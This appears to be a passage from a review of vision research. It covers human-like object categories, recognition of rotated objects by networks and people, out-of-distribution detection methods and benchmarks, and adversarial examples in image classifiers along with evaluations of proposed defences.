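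THINGS contains little information about size or distance. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind human similarity judgments, including "food-related", "metallic or artificial" and "long or thin". The first 36 do not include real-world size or distance, though "spherical or voluminous" comes close. People may not need size or distance to group whales with goldfish and buses with bicycles.

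Different instructions could make the task more informative. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups judged the same 190 objects by visible properties such as size and colour, by function, or by where one would find them. A version about real size could start with the earlier toy car at 1 m and real car at 15 m, whose images are equally high. It could then add an identical real car at 30 m, whose image is half as high. An observer who judges real size should pick the toy as the odd one out, and one who judges image size should pick the furthest car. All three are in the category "car", so knowing the name doesn't help.

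A network could correctly pick the toy car as the odd one out just by recognising toys by their shiny plastic. To test whether it uses distance, researchers would also need to change the distance encoded in its representation of the toy from 1 m to 15 m, which would imply a full-sized car. If the network then stopped picking the toy, and random changes had no such effect, this would show that its grouping depends on distance.

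Some of the networks needed to test for a link between object permanence and human-like categories already exist. Researchers could give the THINGS triplets to the versions of V-JEPA 2 that Xie and Alanwar trained to infer a ball hidden in a box, and to the control versions. They could also train the original V-JEPA 2 on human similarity judgments and repeat the hidden-ball test. It would be evidence of a link if learning about hidden objects brought a network's categories closer to people's, or if learning people's categories helped it keep track of the ball.

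## Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses and places

Most photographs show objects from the angles people prefer. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large collection of three-dimensional models, points out that few people would photograph a television while crouching on the floor behind it. A network trained on such photographs may learn how a television looks from the front but fail to recognize it when it is turned around. Researchers test this by showing networks familiar objects in unusual positions. They also study whether a network can distinguish a strange-looking familiar object from one it has never seen.

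### Overturned buses and household objects

In an early experiment, *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, on pictures of 30 vehicles and street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light. The pictures were made from detailed computer models and had plain backgrounds. From 36 ordinary viewpoints per object, the classifier was right 83% of the time, so the computer graphics alone did not prevent recognition. With random rotations and positions, it was right in only 3.1% of pictures for the median object.

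Rotation doesn't explain all of this drop. The random positions also varied in distance from the camera, and most of the correct answers were for objects close to it. No people took the test, so we don't know how many of the pictures a person could have named.

Small changes could also cause errors. The researchers started from poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and tried 100 random changes to one property at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees, or a change of about 5% in the area the object covered.

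They also report that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. This is only slight evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet misclassified about 99.7% of random poses anyway. Better evidence is that when ResNet-50 misclassified these poses, it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 28% of the time, out of 1,000 possible labels.

Training AlexNet on the difficult poses taught it to recognize the training objects from many sides, but did much less for other objects in the same categories. Its error on random poses fell from 99.7% to 6.7% for the 30 objects it had trained on, and from 99.8% to 89.2% for seven others.

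ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, is a set of real photographs of household objects in odd orientations and rooms. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet, and accuracy drops by about 40 to 45% compared with ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the evaluation for giving classifiers whole cluttered scenes instead of the part of the picture containing the object. A classifier that names the table under an overturned teapot counts as wrong, even if it could have recognised the teapot in a cropped picture.

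*Objaverse* also tests recognition from random directions. It compares how often a model recognises an object in a single picture with how often it recognises the object in at least one of 12 pictures. The gap is large, but part of it would arise even if pose had no effect. A model with an independent 30% chance of being right on each picture would recognise almost 99% of objects at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.7¹²).

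### People and networks on the same pictures

Networks had improved by 2022. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) compared 37 networks, and the best, a version of EfficientNet, failed on 14.5% of random poses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used this network to choose pictures for a test that people could also take.

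The researchers rendered 51 kinds of object without a background. For each object, they selected an upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet had recognised and, if there was one, a rotated view that it had not. Observers chose between the correct name and one of EfficientNet's wrong guesses. For example, EfficientNet had mistaken one rotated canoe for a toaster, so observers chose between "canoe" and "toaster".

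Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern followed each picture. All 24 people then repeated the test with no time limit. The table shows accuracy in per cent; guessing would give 50%.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
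| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

The choice of pictures put the classifiers at a disadvantage, since a similar network, EfficientNet, had already misclassified almost half of the rotated views. But even on the rotated views that EfficientNet had recognised, the five classifiers averaged only 80%, while people were nearly perfect.

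People needed time to recognise rotated objects. Increasing the viewing time from 40 to 150 milliseconds raised their accuracy by almost 19 percentage points on rotated objects and 8 on upright ones. Accuracy rose further without a time limit, but that gain is harder to interpret because people could then read the two names while looking at the picture, and had seen the same pictures before.

Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the extra time lets the brain send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones, which seems to begin after about 80 milliseconds. The five classifiers process each picture in a single pass, without this feedback. The brain may also need the time to gather enough information, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

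At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the classifiers but made different mistakes. To measure this, the researchers calculated how often two observers were both right or both wrong, and corrected for chance:

consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pictures. If they actually agree on 79%, their consistency is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. The classifiers were significantly more consistent with one another than with people.

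Some of the mistakes suggest a reason. The classifiers labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people got it right. People had more trouble distinguishing a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely on overall structure and networks on details. That conclusion fits Geirhos and colleagues' results on texture but rests on few examples.

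Gemini's scores show that a model can match people on this test, but they don't show how it does so. The three-dimensional models of the objects were available online, so Gemini may have seen pictures of them in training. Changing the wording of the instructions lowered Gemini's accuracy on the hardest pictures from 95% to 91%. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, possibly in part because the researchers counted any answer other than the two names as wrong.

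### Recognising a rotation without working it out

Two studies from 2026 examine whether VLMs can reason about rotation, not just recognise rotated objects. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that 12 models averaged 87.8% accuracy at detecting whether an object had been rotated, and the strongest were almost perfect. But the models often failed to estimate how far the object had been rotated. Probes recovered less information about small differences in angle than about large ones, and the models did not fully use the information the probes recovered.

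*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) uses pictures that can look like something else when turned upside down. VLMs could recognise the rotated version when they saw it, but failed to predict it from the original. Their answers sometimes favoured what the picture already showed.

A model can therefore recognise a rotated object without being able to rotate it mentally. It may have learned from many views, or may rely on features that rotation leaves unchanged. People do seem to use a process that depends on the angle, since they take longer to name sketches of everyday objects the further the sketches are turned from upright. Neither study repeats Ollikka and colleagues' test, so they don't show how well the newest models name solid objects in unusual poses.

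### An upside-down chair and an unknown animal

An upside-down chair is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the appearance of the input changes but the correct category does not. An animal of a kind absent from the network's training data is an example of *semantic shift*, in which the input belongs to a new category. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent dimensions. Both shifts can occur together, as when a camera system trained only on daytime images without bicycles records a bicycle at night.

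For a classifier trained on ImageNet, ObjectNet contains both kinds of shift. Objects in the 113 categories that the two datasets share look unfamiliar, and the other 200 categories are new to the classifier. Adversarial examples, the subject of the next section, are usually covariate shifts.

The two kinds call for different responses. A program should recognise the chair and flag the animal. Many detectors can't do both, because they reduce each picture to a single number that measures how unusual it is.

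Suppose the number is the distance between a picture's representation and those of the training pictures. For a network that has only seen upright chairs, an upside-down chair might be at a distance of 6, while an okapi, which the network has never seen but which resembles a horse, might be at 3. Any threshold low enough to flag the okapi would also flag the chair.

People avoid this mistake because they assume that an object stays the same when someone turns it over, moves it further away or puts something in front of it. A network whose representations reflected this assumption might place the upside-down chair at a distance of 1, close to other chairs, and leave the okapi at 3, so that a threshold of 2 would separate them.

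### How detectors score a picture

The simplest OOD detectors use the output of an ordinary classifier. The classifier calculates a number *z* for every category it knows. *Maximum softmax probability* (MSP) applies softmax to these numbers and takes the highest probability as the score:

MSP = exp(z_max) / Σ exp(z_i)

If the score is below a chosen threshold, the program flags the picture as unknown. The method relies on networks being less confident about unfamiliar pictures. Alcorn and colleagues' results give the method some support. Inception-v3 typically gave its correct labels a probability of 0.41 and its wrong ones 0.21, but the network also gave many wrong labels a probability above 0.7.

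An *energy-based* score uses the total instead:

score = log Σ exp(z_i)

Suppose a classifier with three categories outputs 4, 1 and 0 for one picture, and 1, −2 and −3 for another. MSP is 0.94 for both, because it depends only on the differences between the outputs. The energy-based score is 4.07 for the first picture and 1.07 for the second, so it also reflects the weaker evidence for every category in the second picture. Other methods use distance, as in the okapi example.

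Researchers use the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random picture from a known category gets a higher score than a random picture from an unknown one. Suppose that three known pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown ones score 0.7 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a known picture with an unknown one, and the known picture scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Researchers often multiply the AUROC by 100.

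### Why low probability is not enough

Another approach is to train an image generator on the known pictures and flag any new picture to which it assigns a low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained a generator called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks. They then measured the *likelihood* Glow gave to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

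They expressed the results as bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each colour value in a picture. A lower number means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for house numbers. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. Glow therefore gave a typical house number a likelihood about 2^3,300 times that of a typical photograph of the kind it had trained on.

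Two other kinds of generator showed the same pattern, and so did Glow with other image collections. When trained on pictures of clothing, Glow gave a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. But the effect doesn't run in both directions. A Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood, so a researcher who tested only that direction might have thought the method worked.

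A picture can have a high likelihood without resembling typical training pictures, just as the most probable sequence of coin tosses can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin, because mixed sequences are so much more numerous that one of them almost always comes up. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap in a simplified version of Glow to the average and spread of the two collections' pixel values and the shape of the likelihood function.

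### Accepting strange chairs while rejecting new animals

Many tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection leave out familiar objects in unusual poses, such as an upside-down chair. They mix ordinary pictures of known categories with pictures of unknown ones, so a detector can succeed by flagging anything that looks unusual. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced *full-spectrum OOD detection*, in which the test also includes known categories with a changed appearance, and the detector has to accept them.

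This can reduce the AUROC considerably. Suppose the earlier example also included a picture of an upside-down chair that scored 0.4. Both unknown pictures would score higher, so only five of the eight pairs would be in the right order, and the AUROC would fall from 0.83 to 0.63.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The shifted pictures were digits from envelopes and house numbers. The table gives AUROC, multiplied by 100, for MSP and the researchers' own method, SEM.

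| Unknown pictures | MSP, MNIST digits only | MSP, shifted digits added | SEM, MNIST digits only | SEM, shifted digits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notMNIST (letters) | 88.8 | 32.5 | 99.5 | 96.7 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 99.4 | 39.7 | 95.0 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 98.7 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 69.3 |
| Textures | 99.3 | 64.3 | 77.3 | 74.5 |

With the shifted digits included, MSP did worse than guessing on letters and clothing. The network was typically more confident about an MNIST-style letter than about a real digit in another style. The shifted digits made up 78% of the known pictures, so these scores mainly reflect how the detector handled them.

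SEM estimates how probable the network's final representation is, and subtracts an estimate based only on style:

SEM = log p(final representation) − log p(style)

The style part uses the average and spread of the responses in the network's first layer. These statistics contain almost no information about which digit or object a picture shows, but Yang and colleagues found that the style part alone scored at least 99.8 on the four collections in the table when the known pictures came only from MNIST. A high score on the usual test is therefore poor evidence that a detector can recognise a new category.

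SEM's approach would probably help less with pose. Turning a picture of a chair upside down barely changes its overall brightness and contrast, so there is little difference in style to subtract. A detector would need some other way to treat the two views as the same object.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) ran a full-spectrum test with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, adding pictures with blur and other damage, pictures in different artistic styles, and a newly collected set of photographs. For unknown categories that are hard to tell from the known ones, MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0 in the ordinary test to 60.8 in the full-spectrum test. The highest AUROC from any combination of training and scoring methods fell from 82.2 to 69.7. None of the added sets isolates pose, so these scores don't show how detectors handle rotated objects.

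*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that modern detectors flagged known categories in a new style more readily than new categories, even when a separate measure of visual similarity placed both about equally far from the training pictures.

It is debatable whether a detector should always accept a known object that looks strange. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown, and that rejecting such pictures wastes a classifier's ability to generalise. But their classifier's accuracy on known categories fell from 76% to 54% when they added the shifted pictures, so it may be that it would have mislabelled many of the rejected ones. Flagging these is useful for preventing errors, but it is a mistake if the purpose is to discover new categories.

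### Detectors that use vision-language models

CLIP can detect pictures that fall outside a set of known categories without further training. A program compares the picture with a short description of each known category, converts the similarities into probabilities and uses the highest probability as the score. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with a classifier of the same design trained on ImageNet. CLIP was much better at detecting pictures very different from the known categories, with or without covariate shift, but had no clear advantage on unknown categories that resembled the known ones. A linear probe on DINOv2 outperformed the ImageNet classifier in every comparison, so detection can improve without learning from language.

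"Unknown" also means something different for CLIP. Its training pictures probably included okapis, so the test shows whether it can tell that an okapi is missing from a list, not whether it can notice something it has never seen. Computer-generated shapes with no name, like those in Bonnen and colleagues' test, would be better for testing that.

*COOkeD* (2025) notes that researchers mostly test CLIP-based detectors on ordinary photographs of objects, which CLIP already classifies well. It combines CLIP's predictions with those of a classifier trained for the task and a probe on CLIP's representations, and reports that the combination is more robust than earlier CLIP-based or classifier-based detectors.

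*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead uses an image generator to identify what kind of shift has occurred, since the right response depends on the cause. A noisy picture may only need cleaning, while a new category needs a new label. Even correctly detecting an unfamiliar object may not be enough for a self-driving car. Alcorn and colleagues note that a car can't simply reject an oncoming object it doesn't recognise, because it still has to estimate some of the object's properties to react safely.

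## Adversarial examples and the features models rely on

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that it fools a model but not people, unlike an upside-down chair, which confuses a classifier by accident. Researchers limit the size of the alteration and look for the worst case within that limit. A common limit restricts how much each colour value in a picture can change. Many tests allow a change of 8/255, or about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1.

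*Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures for which a network gives the right answer on every altered version within the bound. This is much stricter than ordinary accuracy, because a picture doesn't count if the network gets even one of a vast number of altered versions wrong. Nobody can check them all, so researchers search for errors, and a weak search makes a network look more robust than it is.

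### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a simple weighted sum can be vulnerable. If every input value moves by a small amount in whichever direction raises the sum, the effects add up:

change in score = change per value × average weight size × number of values

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose each value changes by 0.004, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in the direction that raises the score. If the average weight size is 0.01, the score rises by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 6. If one category's lead over another grows by 6, softmax multiplies the odds between them by e⁶, or about 400.

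Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the typical shift is 0.004 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.016. A network can therefore tolerate visible random noise and still fail on a change too small to see.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave much like weighted sums, partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train. They altered handwritten digits using a method that treats the network as linear, changing each pixel value by up to 0.25. People could still read the digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them. Including altered digits in the training, a practice called *adversarial training*, reduced the error rate on altered digits to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%.

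*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. Many networks are made up of linear pieces joined together, and the explanation assumes that a picture and its altered version lie on the same piece. The paper found that the line between them crosses many pieces, more than a line in a random direction does. This rules out the literal version, but the network may still respond roughly as a weighted sum would if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, just as short straight segments can form a nearly straight line.

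The linear argument explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why training would make a network sensitive to patterns that people can't see.

### Features that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that such patterns help identify the category. They defined a feature as any number calculated from a picture. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and *non-robust* if a change within the bound can destroy or reverse that correlation.

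Suppose a faint pattern has an average strength of +0.01 in photographs of dogs and −0.01 in photographs of cats. If changing each pixel by 0.03 can shift the pattern's strength by 0.03, it can make the pattern in a typical cat photograph look like a dog's. Changing the shape of the cat's ears would take much larger changes to the pixels. Ordinary training leads a network to use both the pattern and the ear shape, because both improve its accuracy.

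To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new label for each training picture in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it the new label, then stored it under that label. To a person, the resulting collection looks full of mistakes, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". They trained new networks on this collection alone and tested them on normal photographs with the correct labels.

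They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as labelling every dog a cat. The table gives percentage accuracy on normal photographs. Restricted ImageNet uses a selection of ImageNet's categories.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
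| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result with the fixed rule is more striking, because a network that had learned from the visible animals would call every real dog a cat. These networks must have learned from the slight alterations, and what they learned also worked on unaltered photographs. The alterations therefore contained patterns that occur in real pictures of the new category, and didn't only exploit quirks of the first network.

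This also helps explain why an alteration made for one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule. The architectures that learned most from these pictures tended to be the most easily fooled by alterations made for the original network.

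In a further experiment, the researchers made pictures that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with some robustness. When they repeated the procedure with the features used by an ordinary network, the new network had almost none. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

Other researchers have qualified these conclusions. Gabriel Goh calculated that some information from the visible objects could leak into the version with random labels, but only enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. The fixed rule guards against this because any leak would favour the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples exploit only flaws in a model. Ilyas and colleagues accept this,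 but claim that non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable, even if there are other causes.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, agrees that these features are more than noise in one training set. It suggests that people may miss them because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't grasp patterns spread across a whole picture. It remains unclear whether the features belong to the animals themselves or come from the way people take, select and compress photographs. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because its training and test pictures came from the same collections. Testing the networks on photographs from a different source would help.

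### Whether adversarial examples are a distribution shift

Adversarial examples are usually covariate shifts, but unlike blur or an odd pose, they exploit the weaknesses of a particular model. Whether an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could catch one depends partly on whether the image lies outside the *data manifold*, the range of pictures that the data source could produce.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that ordinary adversarial examples leave this range. They used pictures of letters made by a program that varied the font, position, size and angle, so they knew exactly which pictures were possible. For each altered picture, they searched for the closest one the program could have made with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original, so the alteration had moved the picture straight out of the range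 instead of towards another possible letter.

A detector that could measure the distance to the range would catch these examples, but nobody can describe the range exactly for photographs. An attacker can also choose an alteration that fools the detector. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) cites earlier work in which otherwise very robust out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors failed in this way.

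Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, linked adversarial examples to a more familiar shift, random noise. They asked how close the nearest error should be, given how often a network errs on noisy copies of a picture. If a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, then

distance to the nearest error = σ × z

where σ is the strength of the noise and z depends on the error rate. It is the number of standard deviations above the average that a normally distributed value exceeds with that probability. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, so with noise of strength 0.1 the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which puts a typical noisy copy at 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer.

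Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors they could find for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most were at roughly the predicted distance. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as one would expect from the networks' errors on noisy pictures. A nearly flat boundary is also a good approximation, even if the network consists of many pieces.

Training with noise also moved the nearest error further away. Ford and colleagues trained with noise much larger than the alterations they tested, while Goodfellow and colleagues, who found that noise hardly helped, used noise no larger than the alteration, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A detector that flags noisy pictures could still easily miss an alteration 20 times smaller than the noise.

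Some adversarial examples lie within the data's range. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which that range is known exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere the point is on. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a targeted search still found errors on the spheres, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

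Gilmer and colleagues proved that this follows from the geometry. For any network in *n* dimensions, the average distance to an error on the inner sphere is at most about z/√n, where z is the value a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/√500, or 0.10. Doubling the distance would require doubling z, which means cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

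This doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable. With unlimited training data, a simpler network suited to the task learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. The theorem may also not apply to photographs, because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist if each category's examples are concentrated in a small region.

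Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples within the range of more realistic data, although these were harder to find. For letters, they searched among the changes that the letter program could make, such as a small rotation. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, they used image generators to approximate the range, and found changes such as removing the tail of an 8. Models that misclassify these pictures are making ordinary mistakes on possible inputs, and training on the pictures improved accuracy on normal test pictures. An OOD detector should accept such pictures, so it would not prevent these errors.

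Detecting an alteration is difficult even when it leaves the range. A robust detector accepts and correctly labels the original picture, and either flags or correctly labels every version altered by no more than a set amount. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with such a detector could use it to build a classifier that is robust to alterations up to half that size.

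Suppose a detector is robust up to 8/255, and someone has altered a picture by at most 4/255. If the detector accepts the altered picture, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector flags the picture, the classifier searches everything within 4/255 of it for a picture that the detector accepts. It always finds one, because the original is within that distance. That picture is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so the detector labels it correctly.

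This search would take far too long to run on a real network. The result is still a useful check on published claims, because robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computing time, and the construction needs no extra data. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier at the time reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Researchers later defeated many of these detectors.

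An OOD detector that reliably caught small worst-case changes would therefore be almost as great an advance as a robust classifier. The proof doesn't apply to pictures of an okapi or any other new category, because they aren't slightly altered pictures of a known category.

### Testing human-like assumptions

A network that combined several views of an object, as people do, might make fewer accidental mistakes, but it could still fail on an object designed to mislead it. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Anish Athalye and colleagues made solid objects that classifiers misidentified from many viewpoints. The best known is a 3D-printed turtle. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles.

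The researchers designed the turtle's surface pattern to fool the classifier from many viewpoints. Averaging the classifier's answers over several photographs would only have strengthened the conclusion that it was a rifle. Consistency across views therefore doesn't protect a network that relies on the wrong features. The object was still turtle-shaped, so a network that relied on three-dimensional shape might have recognised it.

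Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to make networks more robust by imitating another aspect of human vision. The eyes are always moving, so a person sees an object at many positions and levels of sharpness. Their network receives four copies of each picture, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise and small changes in position, contrast and colour. It also combines the predictions of several layers, because they found that when an alteration fools the final layer, earlier layers are often still largely correct. For each category, the network uses one of the higher scores across the layers, but not the highest, so that no single layer can determine the answer.

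The researchers reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on the harder CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and 78% and 51% with it. When they altered a picture to fool the network, the changes tended to make sense to people, such as features of the other animal. They proposed that networks with this property will usually be robust.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the publicly available version of the defense, which did not use adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 pictures from each collection, with alterations of up to 8/255.

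| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| Standard search for errors | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Search adapted to this network | 10.9 | 13.6 |

This accuracy is barely better than that of a program that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 picture, which would score 10% no matter how the pictures were altered. The standard search had failed because the network's randomness and its way of combining layers made its scores vary erratically, so the search had little indication of where the nearest error was. To confirm this, Zhang and colleagues modified the network so that every picture had an error nearby. The original tests found that error for only 60% of the pictures.

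The re-evaluation was also flawed at first, because its alterations exceeded the bound by up to 20 times (Fort, 2025, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*). The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues could not test the adversarially trained networks because they were not public, so the 78% and 51% remain unconfirmed.

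The defence is a poor test of whether varied views help people avoid such errors, because all four copies come from the same altered picture, while a person who moves around a real object receives new information. But the re-evaluation shows that changes that make sense to people are not reliable evidence of robustness. Some alterations that made the network fail looked meaningful, and others looked like noise.

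### Whether altered pictures affect people

These alterations may affect people more than the definition suggests. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, adapted many different models to imitate the early stages of human vision, then altered pictures to fool them. The alterations influenced the answers of people who had only limited time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report an effect on people. Some of the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe as incomprehensible may therefore affect human vision without people noticing them.

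However, influencing people's choices is a weaker effect than causing the confident mistakes networks make. A person may lean slightly towards "clock" and still see an elephant. People influenced under time pressure might also correct themselves if they looked longer, as Ollikka and colleagues' participants did with rotated objects.

Studies of whether people can guess a machine's answer disagree. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people reliably anticipated the machine's labels for many kinds of picture, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and answer options. Some participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Choosing the machine's label from a short list is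 therefore weak evidence that people and networks see the same thing.

### How robust the best networks are

The most dependable way to make a network more robust is still adversarial training. Instead of minimising the average error on the original pictures, it minimises

average over pictures of [ largest loss from any change within the bound ]

Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a human preference about which features the network may use. The preference is narrow because it concerns small changes to pixels, not whether objects are solid or keep their shape.

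RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares networks on a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. An older copy of its CIFAR-10 table, reproduced on the web page *Initial Query*, lists a best robust accuracy of 71.07% at 8/255. That network, published in 2023, scored 93.27% on unaltered pictures and had trained on 50 million additional synthetic ones. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 78% and described it as a 5-point improvement, which implies a previous best of about 73%. The same calculation gives a previous best of about 42% on CIFAR-100.

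A perfect robustness score may not be the right goal. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues examined the limits of robustness using scaling laws, which describe how results change as networks and training grow, and an evaluation by people. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels across, so an alteration within the usual bound might turn a blurry deer into something that people would also call a horse. The standard score would count "horse" as an error, even though people would give the same label. Fort reports that alterations within the bound often match human perception when they target strong multi-resolution networks. Researchers would need people to label the same altered pictures to separate these cases from real failures.
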